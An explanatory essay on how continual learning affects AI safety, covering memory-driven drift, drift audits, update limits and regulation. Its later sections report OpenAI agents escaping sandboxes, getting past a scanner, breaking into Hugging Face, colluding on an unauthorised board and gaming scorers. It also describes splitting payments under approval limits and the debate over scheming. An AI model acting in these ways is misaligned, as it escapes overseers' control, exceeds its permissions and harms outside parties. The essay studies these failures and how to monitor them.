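So far the agents had learned from what users said or how they rated a response. An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this possibility as *value systematization*, Richard Ngo's term for when an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a person who cares about honesty, fairness and kindness might decide that all three matter only because they increase welfare. That person has become a utilitarian and may now accept a lie they would once have rejected.

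Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeping agent has instructions to pay suppliers promptly and to get a second signature on large payments. One Friday, a large payment is due and the second signatory is away. The agent decides that both rules exist to protect the firm and concludes that a late payment would do more harm than a missing signature. Without a memory, the agent loses this conclusion when the session ends, but if it writes the conclusion down, it may skip the signature whenever the second signatory is away.

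There is reason to expect such reflection, because agents' goals will sometimes conflict and agents will meet situations in which nobody has told them what people would want. Developers may encourage it too. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse those values after careful reflection.

The natural objection is that an agent can improve its strategies without questioning its goals. A bookkeeper can find a faster way to pay suppliers without asking whether suppliers ought to be paid, and developers could train agents not to question their instructions. The essay argues that planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so even a purely practical agent will learn to question goals, though it is less certain to question its highest ones.

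The misevolution experiments mostly support the objection. The refund agent's prompt set a target score of at least 90, and the agent cited this target when it explained the refund. It had learned a new strategy from its memory for a goal it already had, although Shao and colleagues say that its goal drifted. The medical agent also learned a new strategy for an existing goal, and its advice could have killed the patient, so an agent can become dangerous without new values.

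Notes can also turn a temporary priority into a lasting one. When users in the experiments by Liang and colleagues asked for speed on one task, only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task. Depending on the model, 77% to 99% of the notes recorded speed as a standing goal. The agents attributed this goal to the user and did not reach it through deep reflection. But the result shows that agents can write goals as well as strategies into memory, and that those goals affect later work, because the notes about speed also made agents skip safety checks. No experiment has yet shown an agent revising its own deeper values through reflection and then saving the result.

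### Values that spread through shared memory

A company with several agents has good reason to let them share what they learn. Coding agents that work on one task may already read the same instruction file. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent can read the bookkeeping agent's notes, it doesn't have to learn the suppliers' names itself, but it may also pick up the lesson that signatures are optional when someone is away.

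*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* summarises Alex Mallen's argument that the values most likely to spread are those that make an agent want long-term influence. Unlike an agent that cares only about today's invoices, an agent with such values has a reason to shape what later agents want, so it may write notes for that purpose. Even if influence-seeking agents are rare at first, their notes could therefore have a disproportionate effect.

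Adele Lopez has documented a partial precedent in chatbot characters that encouraged users to share prompts other people could use to recreate them. Those characters needed human help to spread, which a shared memory would make unnecessary.

The objection about strategies applies here too. Agents might share methods for handling suppliers while keeping the values they learned in training, and an agent could reject a colleague's note that conflicts with those values. The little evidence available is mildly reassuring. Liu and colleagues monitored agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents could change their own configurations after reading each other's posts. They tentatively concluded that this interaction may not make agents less safe. However, a public forum is a weaker test than a memory that every agent in a company reads before starting work. Even if values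 did not spread through such a memory, bad strategies could, and a whole department would then handle refunds according to one agent's mistaken lesson.

### The benefits and limits of readable notes

People can check notes written in plain language before the agent uses them again. The owner can delete the sentence about signatures or add that it applied only on one Friday. A monitoring program can inspect everything the agent has decided to keep and block a dangerous entry. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that this visibility would disappear if the agent stored its memories in a form only the model could interpret. The agent could then carry long chains of reasoning from one step to the next without writing anything a monitor could read.

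Deleting a bad note undoes its effect only if no copies or later notes contain the same lesson. Agents can correct some bad notes themselves. When Xie and colleagues gave models a tool for correcting misleading memories, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round unsafe rate on advice questions fell from 67% to 19%. The researchers added web search at the same time, which may explain part of the improvement. Most models became worse at spotting misleading entries over successive rounds.

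If the bookkeeping agent writes 20 notes of 50 words every working day, it will have produced 130,000 words after six months, about the length of a long novel. The owner will not read that much, so another model will probably have to check the notes.

The same notes would take up less than a megabyte, while the 480 billion weights of Qwen3-Coder need almost a terabyte at two bytes each. An agent whose learned personality consists of a few text files could therefore copy itself much more easily than one whose learning is in its weights, though the copy would still need a suitable model to run the files. Even so, according to the essay, hidden values in an unreadable shared memory are the greater danger.

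A more basic problem is that a harmful note may look harmless to a reviewer. A note that the user wants to avoid repeated confirmations, for example, records an ordinary preference. Liang and colleagues found that even ratings of how far a note exceeded the original instruction did not consistently predict how unsafely the agent would act on it, and they concluded that reading the notes is not a sufficient audit. Reviewers also have to test the agent with and without the notes. Readable memory is therefore likely to be more useful for tracing and removing a bad habit than for predicting one.

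## Auditing a system that keeps changing

Testing an agent with and without its notes takes time, as does any thorough audit. If the agent keeps learning while the testers work, their report describes an earlier version of it.

In an audit, testers ask a model thousands of questions, count the bad answers, and use that sample to estimate how often the same model will go wrong on similar questions. Applying that estimate to the product customers use later assumes that the product still behaves like the model that was tested. This is automatically true of a frozen system, but it requires evidence if the system keeps learning. Oxford AIGI describes evaluations of learning systems as having a half-life, because any interaction may move the system a little further from the version that was tested.

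Outside auditors already face a mild form of the problem, since AI companies sometimes update a model without changing the name customers use for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

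### The last-mover advantage

Because safety training comes late, it can correct bad tendencies that a model picked up from its training text, and in a frozen model nothing later undoes the correction. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that safety training loses it when an agent learns on the job. What the agent learns there keeps changing it after safety training has ended.

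Filtering the training data becomes less useful for the same reason. A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's initial training data. If a frozen model is given that material later, it can use only what fits in its context, whereas an agent that retains what it reads could accumulate the material over weeks. A malicious customer could also supply it one item at a time, which is harder to catch than a complete dataset sent to a company's retraining service, where a filter can examine everything at once.

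A developer could try to recover some of the advantage by making safety part of every later update. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) lists several methods, including SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into later training, and LDIFS, which penalises the model for moving away from its earlier state. In general form, a penalty of this kind makes the training procedure minimise

L(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ₀)

where L is the error on the new task, θ₀ is the released weights, D measures how far the model has moved from them, and λ sets the price of moving. The penalty makes a large change expensive without forbidding it, so a strong enough reward on the job can still outweigh it. Such methods may slow the drift, but the developer still has to test how much remains.

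### Sixty-seven versions in two weeks

Suppose the developer of the wholesaler's bookkeeping agent retrains it every five hours, Cursor's fastest pace, and an auditor needs an assumed two weeks to examine one version. At 4.8 versions a day, the developer produces 67 new ones before the audit is finished.

The developer could run a smaller automated test on every version instead. Say the released version refuses 99% of harmful requests, and the developer wants to notice a fall to 98%. That sounds minor, but it means the agent complies twice as often. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of prompts needed for each version:

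n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.02) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Testing all 67 versions for just one behaviour takes about 155,000 prompts.

Running 155,000 prompts is practical when they are short questions that another model can grade. Running that many tests is impractical if each is a month-end close lasting several hours, or if a human expert has to probe for weaknesses. The calculation also underestimates the number of prompts needed. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about three of the 67 versions will look different even if nothing has changed. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the fortnight below 5% raises the requirement to about 5,200 prompts per version. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Kaplan found that answers to paraphrases of the same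 question were similar enough to multiply the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise a requirement of 2,300 prompts to 6,900.

Separate copies for each customer multiply the work again. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes a scenario in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day, and testing each with 2,300 prompts would take roughly 1.7 billion prompts. Nobody would test them all, so the developer would have to test a sample or wait until a less demanding check detected a change.

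The same slides suggest some checks that need fewer resources. Classifiers can inspect outputs while the agent works, and probes can read its internal activity using a fraction of the compute. Metamorphic tests check that behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes, so they work even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, the bookkeeping agent should require a second signature whatever the supplier's name is. As of February 2026, researchers had not yet applied these tools to continual learning, and the slides describe them as probably insufficient.

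Repeating a test can also make it less reliable. If the agent learns from its test sessions, it may learn to pass the test without becoming safer. The developer can prevent this by testing a copy with learning switched off. But if the developer releases only the versions that pass, over many rounds it will still favour versions that happen to suit that test, so it also needs new questions.

### Why the released version must be the reference

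An audit that compares each version only with the one before it, because only the latest update is new, can miss a gradual change. Suppose every update lowers the refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points. The table shows the chance that a test with 2,300 prompts per version flags a difference.

| Updates since release | Refusal rate | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the released version |
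|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.95% | about 5% | about 5% |
| 10 | 98.5% | about 5% | 33% |
| 20 | 98% | about 5% | 80% |
| 40 | 97% | about 5% | over 99% |

Comparisons between consecutive versions flag the drift no more often than they raise false alarms. The developer would need about 640,000 prompts per version to reliably detect a single drop of 0.05 percentage points. By the end of the two-week audit, the refusal rate has fallen to 95.65%, and the agent complies with harmful requests more than four times as often as it did at release.

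The developer therefore has to keep a frozen copy of the released version and run it beside the new one. Comparing the new version with an old score is unreliable, because Kaplan's measurements of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The developer should replace the reference version only after a full audit. If every version that passed the small test became the new reference, the agent could lose nearly a point each time without ever failing.

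### Simulating an agent's future

Even a perfect comparison finds drift only after it has happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to anticipate drift by running many copies of a system through long simulated histories before release. One copy of the bookkeeping agent might spend a simulated year with a careful owner, another with an owner who praises speed, and a third with a fraudster. Evaluators could write the inputs beforehand, create simulated users who react to the agent, or let the agent choose its own next task. The reactions matter because an agent's actions partly shape what it experiences later, as when an owner who gets quick payments starts asking for quicker ones.

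At regular intervals, the evaluators switch learning off, test the copy's abilities and tendencies, and then let the history continue. The results show which behaviours the system can reach, and evaluators can use them to estimate how likely ordinary use is to make the system unsafe, how much effort an attacker would need, and how far any one ability or tendency can grow.

The same histories provide training data for a monitor. Each example pairs the system's state and its upcoming interactions with the behaviour that evaluators measured afterwards. Once the product is on sale, the monitor forecasts how a customer's copy will change, estimates the forecast's uncertainty, and warns when the copy becomes hard to predict. A Bayesian model cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues is a small precedent for learning within a session. It predicts how a language model's behaviour will change as evidence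 builds up in its context.

The simulated histories would have to be long. In the customer-service simulation by Shao and colleagues, the agent was stable until round 60, so a test that stopped at round 50 would have passed it. The histories would also have to be realistic. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses Alex Mallen's point that evaluators can invent a memory as large as a real one, but will struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that a real one contains. For example, a note from June may make sense only because of a decision in March and a complaint about it in May.

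Pacchiardi and colleagues raise two further obstacles themselves. Forecasting depends on similar systems staying similar. In a chaotic system, a tiny initial difference d₀ grows roughly as

d(t) ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast is useless once the difference reaches some size D, which happens at t = ln(D/d₀)/λ. Because of the logarithm, better measurement buys little. If differences double every week, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 3.3 weeks. This is why weather forecasts fail at long range even though the equations are well understood.

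The other obstacle is that a learning system may have several stable end states (attractors). All the simulated copies might settle into careful bookkeeping, while a rare sequence of events would lead a real copy to skip signatures, and each payment that went through without trouble would reinforce the habit. As with chaos, evaluators can prove that such a state exists by finding one history that leads to it, but they can't rule it out by collecting good histories, however many they find.

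Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that nobody knows how common these problems are in practice, and that evaluators can find out by starting with today's agents. Developers could then prefer learning methods that are easier to predict. Under a *contractive* update rule, for instance, small initial differences between two copies die out if both receive the same inputs. A developer could also stop an agent from accumulating experience beyond the period that forecasts cover, or install a circuit breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor can no longer track the agent.

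This is a sensible research plan, but it has no experimental results yet. Contraction may also make early lessons fade along with early differences, so the agent could forget by June what the owner told it in January. The circuit-breaker avoids that problem, but it works only if the monitor detects that its forecasts have become unreliable.

### A calibrated test for drift

Kaplan's instrument only measures whether a changed model behaves differently from a reference, and how large a change the test could have missed. He tried it on two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not.

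The test has 30 questions about whether the model would take resources or access that its task does not require and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, each in six paraphrases. It also includes 35 harmful requests. A separate model classifies the replies. Kaplan first compared each model with itself, where the true drift is zero. On the self-interest questions, two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the differences averaged 0.6 points across the 40 versions and settings tested.

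The smallest drift that the instrument can detect 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84, as before). Halving this limit takes four times as many questions. In the comparisons that showed little or no drift, the limit ranged from 2.5 to 10.8 points on self-interest and from 11 to 23 points on harmful requests. The set of 35 harmful requests was therefore far too small to detect a fall from 99% to 98%. A better classifier would hardly help, because the existing one accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability.

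To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a growing share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, compared with the same model trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
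|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At the 75% harmful level, the same Qwen weights would pass an audit with reasoning on and fail badly with it off. At that level, 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, hid about four-fifths of the drift. The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it did not seem to be concealing bad intentions. But companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, which could expose customers to the hidden drift. Kaplan concludes that auditors should test models with reasoning both on and off.

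An auditor with access to the model's internals can see more. When 75% of the training data was harmful, a measure of power-seeking in Qwen's internal activity had already moved 71% of the way to its value in the version trained only on harmful data. But such measures also respond to harmless changes. Training on correct advice alone shifted this measure about twice as much as the further shift from harmful content, without making the model's behaviour on self-interest any worse.

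The measured change also depends on the reference model. Comparing against a model trained on correct advice isolates the effect of the harmful answers, which helps a researcher looking for a cause, but an auditor of a live product needs the total change from the unmodified model. Training on correct advice cut refusals of harmful requests by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off and by 19 points in Llama, relative to the unmodified models. An auditor who used only the correct-advice model as the reference would miss this loss. Kaplan labels these observations exploratory, but they agree with Bach and colleagues' finding that harmless training data often weakens safety behaviour.

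Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into Qwen's context, without any training, and Qwen's answers did not measurably shift. This looks better than the memory experiments, in which a few notes changed behaviour, but Kaplan ran the test only with reasoning on, the setting that had hidden a lot of drift elsewhere.

All of this drift came from deliberately fine-tuning small models, so the results do not show how quickly a product like Composer would change. The questions also look like tests (two model judges rated them 6 out of 7 on average for this), so a model that deliberately behaved better when tested could hide its drift. Among the self-interest questions, at least, the more test-like ones showed no less drift than the others.

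### Updates that cannot leave a tested region

Another approach is to limit the updates so that a certain kind of drift cannot occur. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region T around the released weights in which every possible model meets a chosen standard:

for every θ′ in T, E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

Here φ measures failure on an input x with correct answer y, E is the average over the kind of data that matters, and δ is the highest acceptable failure rate. The simplest region is a box, which gives each weight its own upper and lower limit. If a weight may lie between 0.35 and 0.50 and an update moves it to 0.62, the procedure sets it to 0.50. Once every weight is within its limits, the model meets the standard no matter what data produced the update, even if an attacker chose that data.

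To find the box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues pass ranges instead of single numbers through the network. At each layer they calculate the lowest and highest values that any weights in the box could produce, which gives a worst case for every test example. An optimiser then widens the box as long as the worst case stays acceptable, because a wider box leaves more room to learn.

One check then covers all later versions. The check still relies on a finite sample, so the measured worst case has to beat the standard by a margin. For a failure rate between 0 and 1, the margin is √(ln(1/β)/2N), where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of error. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 examples. That is far more than 2,300, but the developer needs them only once instead of 67 times.

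Limiting how far an agent's weights can move reduces its ability to learn. In one experiment, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time. When its weights had to stay inside a plain box, meaning a set range for each weight, it reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used some examples of the second pair to decide which weights needed more room. Without such examples, the best result was 39%. A developer would therefore benefit from knowing in advance roughly what the agent will have to learn, which is difficult if the agent is meant to learn any job.

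Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also applied the method to hate-speech detection with commercial language models. They kept the models' numerical representations of the text fixed and trained only a final layer on top. After updates on five new datasets, the detector's guaranteed accuracy on the original dataset was still useful, often with little loss of performance on the new task. But they didn't change the language models' own weights. The calculated ranges grow looser with every layer, so in a deep network the method can end up freezing the early layers almost completely.

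The guarantee also covers only what φ measures. A box that protects accuracy on hate speech does not limit flattery. To protect the bookkeeping agent's refusal to backdate invoices, the developer would first need a numerical score for that refusal and a representative set of requests. For now, developers can prove narrow properties of small networks, while statistical tests like Kaplan's work on any model an auditor can question.

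### What the law requires after release

European and American rules both allow for products that change after sale, mainly by having the maker plan the changes in advance. The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against those requirements.

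Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count if the provider determined them beforehand and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) also requires developers of such systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as could happen if a recruitment system learned from its own past rejections.

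Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. This should help them deal sooner with risks from systems that keep learning, according to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Regulators therefore have not yet applied these duties to a system that learns.

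The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of a medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer states what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what the effects may be. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it could retrain a scan-reading program on images from new scanners, provided that accuracy stays above an agreed level. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe this as a requirement to show in advance that the updates are safe, and they suggest that their guarantees could serve as evidence.

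Both schemes suit planned updates, but value drift is by definition unplanned. If a high-risk system in Europe drifts out of compliance, the law calls for a new assessment, but only a provider that notices the drift will start one. The Act does not specify how large a fall in refusals counts, how often to test, or which version to use as the reference. An FDA plan can set pass marks, but only for medical devices.

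The wholesaler's bookkeeping agent would probably fall outside both schemes, but it could start with invoices and later learn to help choose job applicants, which is a regulated use. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a provider that considers a system in one of the Act's listed areas not to be high-risk must document that judgement before selling the system. The provider therefore documents it before the system has learned anything from customers.

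Some of the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that such thresholds become a poorer guide if models gain abilities through use. He also asks who should be liable if a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software firm adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may be the least able of the three to detect it. Rules about planned updates do not settle who should be liable.

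Regulators could respond by inspecting individual customers' copies, which Wilf-Townsend warns would raise privacy problems, or by restricting how developers allow their models to change. Oxford AIGI suggests a legal limit on drift, with automatic re-evaluation of any system that moves too far from the version evaluators tested. Regulators would first have to decide how to measure drift. Kaplan's measurements of the same retrained model differed depending only on whether its reasoning was switched on. In one setting the model had barely moved from its reference, and in the other it was 30 points worse.

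## OpenAI's long-running model: persistence and unwanted actions

Even if a model's weights never change, it can behave in ways its testers didn't see if they watch it for 20 minutes and its users leave it running for two days. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026 with an internal general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry, and OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model then misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, retrained the model, added safeguards and restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access.

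### An hour spent on a blocked submission

The clearest example comes from an internal evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to shrink the training adjustments towards the end of a run. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox, a closed-off computer, was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a way past the restriction and then published its code.

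OpenAI reports that earlier models gave up on the GitHub part when they could not get out, so they had apparently made the same mistake about which instructions to follow. The mistake did no harm as long as the models stopped when something blocked them.

A rough calculation shows how much persistence matters. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

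1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of escaping its sandbox on each independent attempt and tries once a minute, its chance of escaping is 45% within an hour and over 99% within eight hours. Real attempts are not independent, since a capable model learns from its failures, and some restrictions may have no weakness to find. But a developer that has tested a sandbox only on models that give up quickly doesn't know how well it will contain a persistent one.

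OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. The model had leaked a useful training trick, but if it had published a customer list, OpenAI would have had just as much trouble retracting it.

### Why approving each action is not enough

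Many assistants have safety controls that check one action at a time. They block forbidden actions and require the user's approval for sensitive ones. These controls work poorly when harm comes from a sequence of actions that each look acceptable.

In another of OpenAI's examples, the model was working on a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model then got past the scanner in several steps. It said in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. Anyone reading the whole record would have understood this, but the scanner did not check what the model was trying to achieve.

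The wholesaler's bookkeeping agent could cause the same kind of trouble with ordinary payments. Suppose the owner has to approve any payment above $10,000, and the agent pays a $36,000 bill in four instalments of $9,000. The control checks that

aᵢ ≤ 10,000

for each payment aᵢ, and all four pass. The owner cares about the total, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄. A limit on the total would fix this case, but the owner would have to know in advance which quantities to add up. In long and varied work nobody can list them all, so OpenAI wants a monitor to consider what outcome the whole sequence is working towards.

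### Four changes before access resumed

OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new adversarial tests so that its tests would resemble real use in content and length. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Such tests are good at catching a known failure if it returns, but they may not reveal new kinds of failure.

OpenAI also trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. Its models had become worse at remembering instructions over long runs. When OpenAI trained the model to remember them, it stayed aligned for longer. The bookkeeping agent could easily have this problem. If it reads 30,000 tokens a day, an instruction from Monday morning not to contact suppliers is 90,000 tokens back by Thursday. An agent that has lost track of the instruction may write to a supplier without deciding to disobey.

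Some misconduct on long tasks may therefore be closer to forgetfulness than to bad intentions. Improving an agent's memory makes it both safer and more useful, so developers have a commercial reason to do so early. Better memory would not have prevented the scanner case, though, because the model knew about the restriction and said that it was circumventing it.

For cases like that, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who checks what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been tuning it to interrupt less often. False alarms add up over a long session. If a monitor checks every ten minutes for two days and has a 1% false alarm rate, it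 will interrupt harmless work about three times. A user who gets used to false alarms may start approving everything.

The remaining change gave users a better view of long sessions, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions. The monitor depends on this view because a user who returns to a paused session may have to judge a whole day's work before deciding whether to let it continue.

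### A small replay and no published rates

OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of internal tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI describes all the ones they missed as low-severity.

OpenAI did not publish the number of replays, the share of bad actions caught or the rate of false alarms. Even if 20 independent replays contained no serious misses, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 replays (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). OpenAI also notes that the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, partly because the model's choices vary and partly because OpenAI could not perfectly reconstruct the environments. OpenAI had built the safeguards after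 studying failures like these, so the replays were an easier test than a new kind of misbehaviour would be.

The low-severity label is also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it could run. In another, the model logged in to other machines to look for a missing resource, and tried but failed to reach some that belonged to other employees.

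All this evidence comes from the company that built the model. The public submission is easy to believe, since it embarrassed OpenAI and other contestants saw it. The claim that the new safeguards are good enough is much harder to assess. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access, but on the day it published this, its investigators connected some of its agents to a break-in at another company.

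### The Hugging Face incident

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with agents that it meant to keep off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped these limits and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI does not say in either post whether this was the long-running model it had paused earlier.

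Persistence was again part of the cause. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one.

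OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked, whereas early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described an attempt to steal solutions.

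The agents already had a general way to cheat, which they had developed within four hours, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood. But they had read the evaluation's published materials and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the days they spent breaking into other systems did not improve their scores.

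METR inferred the motive from the agents' written reasoning. It had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it considered often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in its report.

OpenAI ran these evaluations without its usual customer safeguards or its monitors of agents' written reasoning. In a later test, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the software and standing instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitors.

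An alert helps only if someone understands it and acts. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI failed to act on several such warnings.

Since then, OpenAI has told staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is expanding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping. It is also building exercises in which agents must keep to their original task and permissions when they find new tools or when other agents try to persuade them otherwise. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* adds that the company has expanded its monitoring of reasoning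 in long sessions and training runs. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

### Does training on long tasks create long-range goals?

The Hugging Face agents' goal was to pass a test, and it would have ended when the test did. A model with the goal of having influence for years to come would be more dangerous, because it might behave well through every test while waiting for a chance to pursue that goal. Researchers disagree about whether training on longer tasks makes such a model likely.

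Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) argues that long tasks reward bad strategies more than short tasks do. Apollo, which tests models for deception, defines scheming as covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals. On a long and difficult task, an agent can often do better by collecting resources, misrepresenting information or getting around rules. If these strategies earn reward, training reinforces them. Overseers will penalise the misconduct they notice, so the kinds they miss will still earn reward and become more common.

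Longer tasks can make it worthwhile for an agent to acquire resources first. Suppose an agent can spend two hours obtaining a second computer, which doubles its speed. On a task lasting T hours, it then does 2(T − 2) hours' worth of work instead of T, so it gets more done if the task lasts more than four hours. The detour is useless for a 20-minute coding task, but over a week it raises the agent's output from 168 hours' worth of work to 332.

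Apollo also expects models to plan further ahead, because training tasks that span several context windows will probably reward planning beyond a single window directly. Past tasks fitted inside one window, so reinforcement learning never directly rewarded such planning.

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, answered a similar argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. He was responding to earlier work by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, not to Apollo. Shah agrees that developers could easily train a model to be deceptive by accident. But he says they won't run reinforcement learning on year-long tasks, and he expects "a week or a month at most". (Wiblin, summarizing the episode, gives a week at most for now.) He thinks a model trained this way would by default learn to get a high score by the end of the week, cheating if necessary. Taking over the world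 would be a poor way to do that, so a model would need a much longer-term goal to have a reason to try.

In the example of the second computer, Shah argues that the agent has no use for the machine once the week is over. Apollo's argument explains why an agent would seek resources during a task, but a further step is needed to explain why it would care about anything afterwards. Shah concedes that deception learned on short tasks could plausibly generalise to long ones, but he doesn't expect this by default.

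Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about scheming, thinks that longer training tasks and training specifically for long-range work both make a model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the task. One possible reason is that a goal with no end date may be simpler to learn than one with a deadline. Companies may also want models to have such goals. The wholesaler would like its agent to help keep the firm solvent next year, and the developer may favour models that seem to have that aim, even if every training task ends within a week.

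OpenAI's remark that a long-running model may act on its own for weeks concerns how the model is used, not the length of its training tasks, so it does not refute Shah. The Hugging Face incident fits his prediction about goals fairly well, since the agents were preoccupied with a score. It also fits Apollo's prediction about methods, since the agents gathered credentials and computing power and ignored rules for the sake of a test. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. So an agent can do serious damage while pursuing a short-term goal, and Shah's argument gives no reason to worry less about that kind of harm.

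The agents' cooperation is harder to interpret. Some stopped working on their own tasks and looked for access that might help the group, and others deliberately ended their runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer reacted. An agent interested only in its own score would not normally do this. But some agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a cheated answer, so they may have thought they had little to lose. OpenAI believes the unauthorised cooperation began as a carry-over from training in which agents work as a team.

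### Evidence that could settle the dispute

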